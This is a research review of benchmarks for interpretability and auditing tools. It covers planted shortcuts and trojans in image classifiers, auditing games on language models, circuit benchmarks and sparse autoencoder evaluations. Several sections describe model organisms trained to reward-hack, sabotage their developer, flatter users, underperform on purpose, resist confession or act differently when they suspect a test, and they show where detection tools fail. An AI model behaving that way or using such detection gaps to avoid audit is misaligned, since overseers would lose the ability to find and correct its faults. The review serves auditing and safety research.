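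The review cannot show how much each cause contributes, because the models, data, settings, answers and scores all varied at once. It notes that some methods never came first and suggests they may be unreliable. This is weak evidence, since several methods appeared in only one benchmark and some benchmarks named no winner.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues propose combining the existing benchmarks into a single framework. To separate faulty tests from real differences, the framework would have to run the same methods, with the same settings and scoring, on several networks whose use of each feature is known. Any remaining change in the methods' ranking from one network to another would then have to come from the networks.

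## Searching for planted faults without being told where they are

In the benchmarks described so far, the person scoring a map knows which region to check, but an auditor looking for an unknown fault has to notice something odd in an explanation and work out what it means. A map that marks a timestamp along with twenty other things may not help them much.

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful by planting a fault in a model and asking a person or a program to find it using the explanation, without saying what the fault is. This is closer to a real safety audit than measuring how much attribution falls inside a known region. The results are harder to interpret, though, because a search can fail due to either a poor explanation or a poor searcher.

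### Bugs in animal classifiers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted several kinds of bug in classifiers of birds and dogs. To create a shortcut, they put every bird in the training images against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

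They tried fifteen attribution methods and scored the maps by SSIM in two ways. The first compared each map with an ideal one that marks the whole background and nothing else. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. The second compared each map with the same method's map of the empty background, leaving out the animal's outline. Every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and the highest score went to VarGrad, one of the two that scored below 0.08 in the first comparison. The second score mainly shows that adding an animal hardly changed the rest of the map, so an edge detector might also score well.

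For a second bug, the researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared the maps of a mislabelled image with the maps of the same image from a network that had learned the correct label. The maps were very similar, with SSIM scores between 0.73 and 0.99, so they are a poor way to find labelling errors. They could still be faithful, since a network can use a dog's face to memorize the wrong label as well as the right one.

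The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw images, predictions and attribution maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
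| Learned the backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most people who saw the model with the background shortcut reported that the maps highlighted an unexpected part of the image, yet some still recommended the model. People rejected the mislabelled model more firmly, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. An auditor most needs the map when a shortcut produces the right answers, because the fault can't then be seen in the predictions.

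### Shortcuts that the user has not guessed

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) distinguished shortcuts the user suspects from shortcuts the user has never thought of in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognize dog breeds. In each task, they tied one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a slight background blur.

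They tested whether each network relied on a shortcut for a given class by adding the shortcut to images that the network had not assigned to that class. The score is the fraction of these images that switch to the class, so 180 switches out of 200 images give a score of 0.9. Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as defective, and networks that scored below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut counted as normal.

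Three of the comparisons they made for the attribution methods were:

- Known shortcut: the defective network's map of a tagged X-ray against an ideal map that marks only the tag. High similarity is good.
- Unknown shortcut: the defective network's map of an untagged X-ray against the normal network's map of it. High similarity is bad, because the user would see nothing unusual.
- False alarm: the normal network's map of a tagged X-ray against the same ideal map. High similarity is bad, because the normal network ignores the tag.

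The table shows the average SSIM for the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown shortcut | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it fairly strongly when the network did not. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a defect. Some of the similarity in the last row may come from the measure, since two maps that are blank almost everywhere get a high SSIM score.

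For the unknown shortcut, guided backpropagation gave the two networks nearly the same maps. The other methods' scores of 0.35 to 0.39 count as weak similarity by the study's rule of thumb, so their maps did differ. But maps from two sound networks might differ as much, and a user normally has only one network. A more basic obstacle is that even a perfectly faithful map of an untagged X-ray would not show a tag, so an auditor can see the shortcut only by choosing an image that contains it.

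Neither TCAV nor any of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user names, and it detected the tag and the stripes only when the user had named them.

In the accompanying user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group, but not the other, about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

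| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Defective model, uninformed | Defective model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led uninformed users to reject the defective model, and that only TCAV led informed users to reject it. The result is slightly more favourable to SmoothGrad and TCAV than this conclusion suggests, because uninformed users who saw either explanation rated the defective model a point below the normal one. But a rating of 3 indicates hesitation, and a company might well release a model that its testers were unsure about.

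*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score that can compare explanations of any type, whereas SSIM applies only to images.

### Trojans in an image classifier

An auditor who has no image containing the fault can try to generate one. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this with trojans, which are planted associations between a trigger and an unrelated answer. They planted twelve trojans, four of each of three types, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives one example of each type and how often the trigger works.

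| Type | Trigger | Network's answer | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into the image | Bullfrog | 95.8 |
| Style | The whole image redrawn in the style of a jaguar's coat | Vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1 |
| Natural feature | A real fork in the photograph | Cicada | 30.8 |

They first tested sixteen attribution methods on an easy version of the task, using images that already contained a patch. Most struggled to mark the patch better than an edge detector did. The score was the correlation between the map and the whole patch, so it penalized a map that marked only the emoji's mouth, even if the mouth was what the network recognized. Still, a method that can't reliably beat an edge detector when the trigger is visible in the image is unlikely to help someone who doesn't know a trigger exists.

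Casper and colleagues then tested nine feature synthesis methods, which generate an image or patch that pushes the network towards a chosen label. If the network has learned to label photographs with forks "cicada", a patch that maximizes the "cicada" score should look something like a fork. The auditor does not need any data that contains the trigger.

To score the methods, the researchers showed the generated images to 1,000 people and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods used an image generator to build adversarial patches, but none helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none worked on the style trojans. Showing people the images from all nine methods at once worked slightly better than any single method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

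The multiple-choice format makes this easier than a real search, because a person may recognize a blurry shape as a fork only when "fork" is on the list.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder version of the task, in which the organizers kept the triggers of four more trojans secret. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Entrants could use any method and had to name each trigger. Two of the five entries named all four, two named three, and one named only the spoon. One of the entries that named all four also beat the previous record of 49% on the original twelve trojans, but style trojans remained hard to find.

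Both entries with perfect scores compared the trojaned network with a clean one. One, TextCAVs, listed concepts that affected the trojaned network's answer but not the clean network's. This comparison is sensible when someone may have tampered with a model and the original is available. It is much less useful for a fault the model acquired in ordinary training, because no clean copy exists.

### Auditing language models

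A language model's fault can be an objective or a habit that appears only in certain conversations. Researchers plant such faults mostly by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. An auditor with black-box access can only question the model, while one with white-box access can also read its activations, the numbers it computes internally.

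In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game on a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, or getting high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams searching for the objective found it. The teams had several tools, including sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can try to interpret, so their success does not show how much interpretability added. In another game that *AuditBench* cites, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

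Human teams are expensive and can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so researchers increasingly use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that the company used to test its own Claude models. The agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and such an agent audit five models together. The pair identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, so this shows only that the audit catches open sabotage.

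AuditBench is a much larger test, with 56 versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of fourteen planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Each behaviour appears in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two kinds of training against confessing it. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and then names ten candidate behaviours. It succeeds if any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it sixteen times on every model with each of thirteen sets of tools. The table shows some of the overall success rates.

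| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0 |
| Many messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2 |
| Many answers whose opening words were fixed in advance | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from Petri, a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9 |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools were all black-box and used a second model to write many varied prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques scored about 35%, no better than ordinary chat.

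These success rates do not measure false positives. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent can name nine wrong behaviours without penalty. An investigator who reported ten suspicions about every model would be of little use in a real audit.

### What access to the model's internals added

White-box tools raised success rates on some AuditBench models and lowered them on others. In the easiest group, which was trained on documents describing the behaviour, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with ordinary chat to 46.9% with a white-box tool. For models with the stronger of the two kinds of training against confession, white-box tools lowered the average by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Success across all tools ranged from 51.3% in the easiest group to 22.2% in the hardest, so how a model was trained mattered at least as much as most of the tools.

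One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about the regulation of AI. In a model from the easiest group, the agent found this behaviour in one of sixteen runs with ordinary chat. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features related to AI governance, and in fourteen with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Two of the black-box tools reached fifteen, so access to the model's internals helped but wasn't necessary to find this behaviour.

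Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped reveal this. When the auditors had the model write the user's messages, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent used this clue to find the behaviour in up to fifteen of sixteen runs.

A tool can also find the right evidence without helping the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A low success rate does not prove that an explanation was unfaithful, because a stronger agent might have made better use of the same evidence.

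Questioning a model works best when the model describes itself accurately. *Pando* (2026) controls for this with 720 models trained to follow known decision rules, such as when to buy a car. Some explain their decisions faithfully, some unfaithfully and some not at all. When the explanations were faithful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every white-box method. Auditors need white-box methods least in that case, but the paper also found that most of these methods fail despite their access to the model's internals.

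### Whether planted faults are unusually easy to find

The obvious worry about all these tests is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues raised it about trojans, because planting one usually creates a very strong link between the trigger and the answer. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found direct evidence of the problem in language models. They gave ordinary web text to a model before and after fine-tuning and computed the average difference in its activations:

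δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

Here h is the list of activations in a middle layer at one of the first few words. The text was unrelated to the planted behaviour, yet δ often revealed it. The researchers translated δ into words, and also added it to the model's activations as it generated text. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the translated words included "culinary". When δ was added to that model's activations, a request for a joke about a barista produced text about a method for baking cakes.

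An AI agent given this information identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, after at most five exchanges with each. An agent without the information identified it for 39%, even with fifty exchanges.

These traces seem to arise because the training data is narrow. If every document is about cakes, the model can improve by favouring cakes whatever the input. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent no longer reliably identified even the general subject. In some models, this also weakened the planted beliefs. Broad training for conversation, which is closer to how developers train the models that people use, left little or no trace.

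A fault that appears less often in a model's behaviour might also be harder to detect, so a fair comparison has to hold frequency constant. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with 61 small language models. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. Models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the success of four interpretability tools still varied greatly between them. The most realistic method, which built the quirk into one stage of the model's ordinary training, often produced models that were harder to interpret than the others. No other method was consistently easy or hard across quirks, tools and types of model, so no simple correction would turn a benchmark score into an estimate of how well a tool finds natural faults.

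Some evidence also suggests that planting a fault can make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that narrow fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities. They examined nineteen models from the same collection of quirks using the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into word predictions. The lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and more of their conversational ability (0.61).

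They found a similar pattern in 80 models based on *Pando*. When they retrained each model with a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general ability improved most. This is a correlation, and the training method could affect both ability and readability. But it suggests that a tool may fail on a planted fault because the model is damaged, and might do better on a healthy model with a natural fault.

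The most direct evidence comes from faults that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the language model Gemma was asked to explain a short program and misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 answers, so the misleading names were the main cause.

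They then gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The agent could use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a third tool that describes activations in plain language. All three had helped auditors find planted behaviours in earlier work, but here the agent did no better with any of them than by reading the conversation alone. This held for both models studied and all three families of agent.

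Karvonen and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. Auditors of fine-tuned models can often succeed by looking for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually in the conversation itself, like the parameter names. The tools' output mentioned both the cause and the behaviour in almost every case, but rarely connected them. The plain-language descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

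This is good evidence that success on planted faults does not automatically carry over, but it does not isolate the effect of planting because the task also differed. Auditors of planted faults have to discover what is wrong, while this agent had to judge a specific hypothesis it was given. A tool that is good at suggesting where to look could still be useful for discovering faults even if it fails when used to judge a hypothesis.

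The method also covers only behaviours that a clean edit to the prompt can explain. Karvonen and colleagues give an example of a behaviour it misses, in which a model acts differently because it suspects it is being tested but never mentions this in its output. Developers already use interpretability tools to look for such suspicions in their newest models, but they have no known answers to check the results against.

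## Known circuits and known features inside language models

Researchers can build a mechanism into a network, so that they know where it is, and then test whether an interpretability method finds it. Here, the correct location is a part of the network instead of a part of the input.

That location may be a component, such as one layer, or a direction in activation space. If a layer computes 768 numbers for each word, those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional activation space. A feature here is a property of the text, such as being in French, which the network may record by moving the point in a particular direction.

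### A circuit compiled from a program

A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular task in a network. The standard way to look for one is activation patching:

1. Run the network on a base input and note the output.
2. Run it on a source input that differs in some relevant way, and record one component's activations.
3. Run the base input again, but replace that component's activations with the recorded ones.
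4. If the output changes, the component carries information that matters for the task.

Patching takes its replacement values from a real input, so it is less artificial than covering part of a photograph in grey. It can still create a combination of activations that no single input would produce.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training, so the transformer's circuit is known with certainty. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. Operations that act on each position separately become MLP layers, and operations that move information between positions become attention layers.

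One of their programs computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks every "x" with 1 and all other letters with 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks at the selected positions. For the input "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

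Tracr's transformers alternate attention and MLP layers and always start with attention, so this program fills only two of the four layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Attention 1 | Nothing |
| MLP 1 | Computes is_x |
| Attention 2 | Computes frac_prevs |
| MLP 2 | Nothing |

Patching gives the right answer here. The base input is "xacx", whose last output is 1/2, and the source is "aacx", whose last output is 1/4. Patching MLP 1 changes the last output for "xacx" to 1/4, while patching Attention 1 leaves it at 1/2.

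A circuit also includes connections. In this network, 15 connections are possible between the input, the four layers and the output. The true circuit uses four of them: from the input to MLP 1, from the input to Attention 2 (which needs position information), from MLP 1 to Attention 2, and from Attention 2 to the output. If a method proposes five connections and three are correct, its precision (the share of its proposals that are correct) is 3/5 = 0.6, and its recall (the share of the true connections that it finds) is 3/4 = 0.75. A method that proposed all 15 would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 4/15, or about 0.27.

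Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones. Most are zero, and each variable in the program gets its own dimensions. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to recover programs from Tracr's weights. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals. Nobody can do anything similar with an ordinary language model, so a method that succeeds on Tracr may depend on this tidiness.

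Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions. They trained only the compression matrix, penalizing differences from the original network at each layer. For a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8. It had apparently learned to store each number's target position as a quantity instead of a category. The program was therefore no longer an exact description of the network's computation, even though the network still sorted correctly.

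### Training a network around a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train a new network to contain the same circuit as a compiled one. They assign each component of the compiled network to a component of the new one, apply the same patch to both, and train the new network until the two outputs match. This existing method, called interchange intervention training, never patches the components that have no assigned role.

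Those leftover components can make the answer key wrong. Suppose the assigned component correctly computes 3x + 2, while two leftover components add x and −x to the output. These cancel, so the network's output is always correct, and patching the assigned component also gives the expected result. But when x = 1, patching the first leftover component with its value for x = 4 changes the output from 5 to 8. A method that correctly included this component in the circuit would be marked wrong under the answer key.

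Gupta and colleagues therefore also patch the components outside the circuit during training and penalize any change in the output. In their tests, networks trained without this penalty often had outside components that affected the output, while networks trained with it did not. This held when they replaced activations with averages, but some outside components did affect the output when they set activations to zero. They say this may mean that the circuits are not entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

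The benchmark has 86 networks. Of these, 85 come from compiled programs, and one contains a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found by hand in GPT-2, an early language model. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare ways of finding circuits:

- ACDC patches connections one at a time and discards those that hardly affect the output.
- Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour.
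- Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection, which is much faster.
- EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path between two inputs.

ACDC was significantly better than every other method except EAP with integrated gradients. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, did not clearly show whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better. Hand-found circuits may be incomplete, so testing against a known circuit is an advantage.

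Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until they passed every patching test on the validation data, and the gradients ended up very small. This may be why plain EAP did badly, and it is a problem that integrated gradients was designed to handle.

This weakens a common argument for small test cases, that a method that cannot find a circuit in a tiny network will not find one in a large model. Gupta and colleagues use this argument to describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis. It holds only if the tiny network is easier in every relevant way. A gradient method that failed on the tiny network because of unusually flat gradients might do better on an ordinary model.

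### Ordinary models and injected memories

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, extends the comparison to ordinary language models. One part tests methods that locate circuits. Nobody knows these models' true circuits, so MIB scores a proposed circuit by how well it preserves the model's behaviour when everything outside it is patched, across a range of circuit sizes. Two different circuits could both score well on this perturbation test of components, and a high score would not show that the model normally uses either one.

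The other part tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns the variable's direction from examples where its value is known. Sparse autoencoders, which learn directions without such examples, did no better than individual neurons. An auditor can use distributed alignment search only after deciding which variable to look for.

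Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) injected a memory into a trained language model at a known location. They chose a small set of neurons at random, froze all the other weights, and trained these neurons until the model could recite a new passage. They then tested how well five methods could find those neurons. For example, if the researchers had trained 100 neurons and a method's 100 highest-scoring neurons included 60 of them, its recall would be 0.6.

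All five methods could find the neurons to some extent, and those adapted from network pruning, which removes unneeded parts of a network, did well. The methods' rankings were consistent in a second test, which switched off the neurons each method identified as responsible for a naturally memorized passage. But even the successful methods picked out neurons that were not specific to one passage.

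The injection guarantees where the model changed, but not exactly where it stores the passage. Reciting the text may also depend on neurons that the researchers did not change, and a method that correctly identified one of those would lose points. Ordinary training can spread a memory over far more of the network than this procedure allows.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

Patching individual neurons is often unsatisfactory because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

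Suppose a layer has only two numbers but represents three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An activation of (−1, 1.74) means the second feature is present with strength 2. Someone who knew the three directions could work this out from both numbers together, but not from either one alone.

A sparse autoencoder tries to learn such directions from a large collection of activations. It turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds x from them:

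z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is called a latent, and the corresponding column of W_dec is its direction. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ, so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activation accurately while using few latents. Researchers hope the latents will then correspond to the features the network itself uses.

Newer designs control the number of active latents in other ways. TopK keeps a fixed number for each input, BatchTopK lets the number vary between inputs but fixes the average, and JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold. Matryoshka autoencoders must also reconstruct the activation from only the first part of their list of latents.

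Latents can reconstruct activations well without matching the true features. If two features have orthogonal directions and always appear together with equal strength, a single latent halfway between them reconstructs the activation perfectly. That latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each true direction, and an auditor looking for either feature alone would not find it.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

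Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether sparse autoencoders recover known features from artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and made each activation by adding together about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave every autoencoder 3,200 latents and set it to use 20 at a time, so both settings matched the way the data was made. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

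When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. Yet the reconstructions from these three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would have considered a fairly good result.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the other features.

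By that measure, the failure is less complete than "7–9%" suggests, but it is still serious for safety. The rarest features in this test appear about once in 300,000 activations, and a feature that detects a hidden trigger would also be rare in ordinary text.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to appear together, and others form hierarchies in which, for example, "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the autoencoders only 4,096 latents because they assume that real language models contain more features than any autoencoder has latents.

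Each latent was treated as a detector for the feature it matched best and scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. The best autoencoder design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of each feature reached 0.97, so the information was present in the activations, but the autoencoders did not extract all of it. As in MIB, the supervised method did better.

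The benchmark also showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well but recover the features poorly. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but poor recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, these autoencoders' reconstruction improved and their recovery got worse.

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark, and Matryoshka, which finished first in the other paper, came last. The two papers' scores are not comparable because they measured recovery differently. Training details probably matter a great deal, and it is too early to reject or recommend a design based on either result.

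### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers judge autoencoders by indirect measures. Korznikov and colleagues tested these measures with three baselines, in which part of the autoencoder stays at or near its random starting values:

- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions are random and never change.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
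- Frozen encoder: the weights that decide when a latent responds are random, and training can adjust only the thresholds and the directions.

If the measures detect real features, fully trained autoencoders should clearly beat all three. The headline results were close:

| Measure | Best baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

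The interpretability test has one language model describe a latent from the texts that activate it most, and another use the description to predict which of 100 new texts will activate it. Random guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing tests whether a single latent can identify a concept such as a profession or a language. Causal editing changes latents so that the model outputs, for example, that Paris is in Japan, and checks that it still outputs that Parisians speak French.

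These results use the best baseline for each measure separately, and no single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every measure. The next table shows averages over three training runs for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
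| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder, which did best on causal editing, also has plenty of room to learn, although its directions stay close to their random starting values. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can therefore still reach about 0.6 with almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. A similarity of 0.6 is too low to count as recovery in the synthetic test.

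Some of the other close results are not very informative. The causal editing score is the average of two scores, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving other facts unchanged. An edit that did nothing would fail the first and pass the second, so it would score about 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama-3-8B, the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so a baseline could score nearly as well with edits that had little effect.

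Across all three layers, trained autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, so the baselines did not fully match them overall. Still, an autoencoder with entirely random directions scored 0.69 on sparse probing, so a score of 0.72 is weak evidence that a trained one has found the model's features. With tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

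Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders produce features even for transformers with random weights. Their test applies the logic of randomization checks to autoencoders and has a similar limitation. A random transformer's activations still depend on the words in the text, so an autoencoder may find real patterns in the text that don't reflect anything the transformer has learned.

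### Checking the measures against known features

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the usual measures on the synthetic features from SynthSAEBench. He trained 35 autoencoders and compared each measure's ranking of them with how closely their latents matched the true features.

| Measure | Latents used or removed | Rank correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|---|
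| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 500 | 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 |

Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents linked to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether classifiers for the other classes still work. Spurious correlation removal, which is closer to an auditor's problem, trains a classifier on data in which, for example, all the doctors are men. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

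Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder from the true features. On spurious correlation removal at the usual setting of 10 latents, it ranked below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. On a real language model, when the test removed 500 latents, scores for both removal measures fell during training, which would imply that training makes an autoencoder worse. He recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

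Sparse probing did better, but it stops distinguishing between autoencoders too early. With 16 latents and a single feature to detect, almost every trained autoencoder scored above 99% accuracy, even though their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing is also noisy with only one latent. Chanin estimates that the scores of two autoencoders tested once each must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. In the Gemma results, the trained autoencoder and the frozen decoder differed by 0.029. Averaging over several runs helps, but the benchmark used for those results is too imprecise to settle such a small difference. A newer version of the benchmark, with 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable measure he tested.

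### Whether the same features come back

If a latent corresponds to something real in the model, another autoencoder trained on the same model should learn it too. Chanin cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that autoencoders differing only in their random starting values shared about 30% of their latents.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, instead studied the effect of the amount of training data. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared their latents with those of a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. They matched the encoder and decoder vectors separately. They counted two latents as partners if both matchings paired them, and as strict matches if both cosine similarities were also above 0.7. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B in percent.

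| Design and training data | Partners | Strict matches |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 5 million | 76.2 | 28.4 |
| ReLU, 50 million | 85.3 | 47.3 |
| BatchTopK, 5 million | 66.6 | 2.2 |
| BatchTopK, 50 million | 83.5 | 28.9 |

The smaller autoencoder runs often came close to the reference on reconstruction and several other measures, so one autoencoder can perform almost as well as another even when most of its latents are different. Paired latents with only moderate similarity could also have unrelated meanings. In one pair, one latent responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code.

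The number of partners may overstate the agreement. In two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latents have the same position in both autoencoders' lists, which would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from different random values. Korznikov and colleagues found that the directions stay close to their starting values early in training. Some latents may therefore be partners because they started from the same values rather than because both runs learned the same feature.

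Latents may be meaningful even when agreement is low. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and others found that features which change between runs tend to lie in small groups of dimensions that recur. Different autoencoders may therefore represent the same part of the activation space with different sets of directions. This would be good news for someone who wants to know what information a model holds, but less so for an auditor who wants to attribute a behaviour to one latent.

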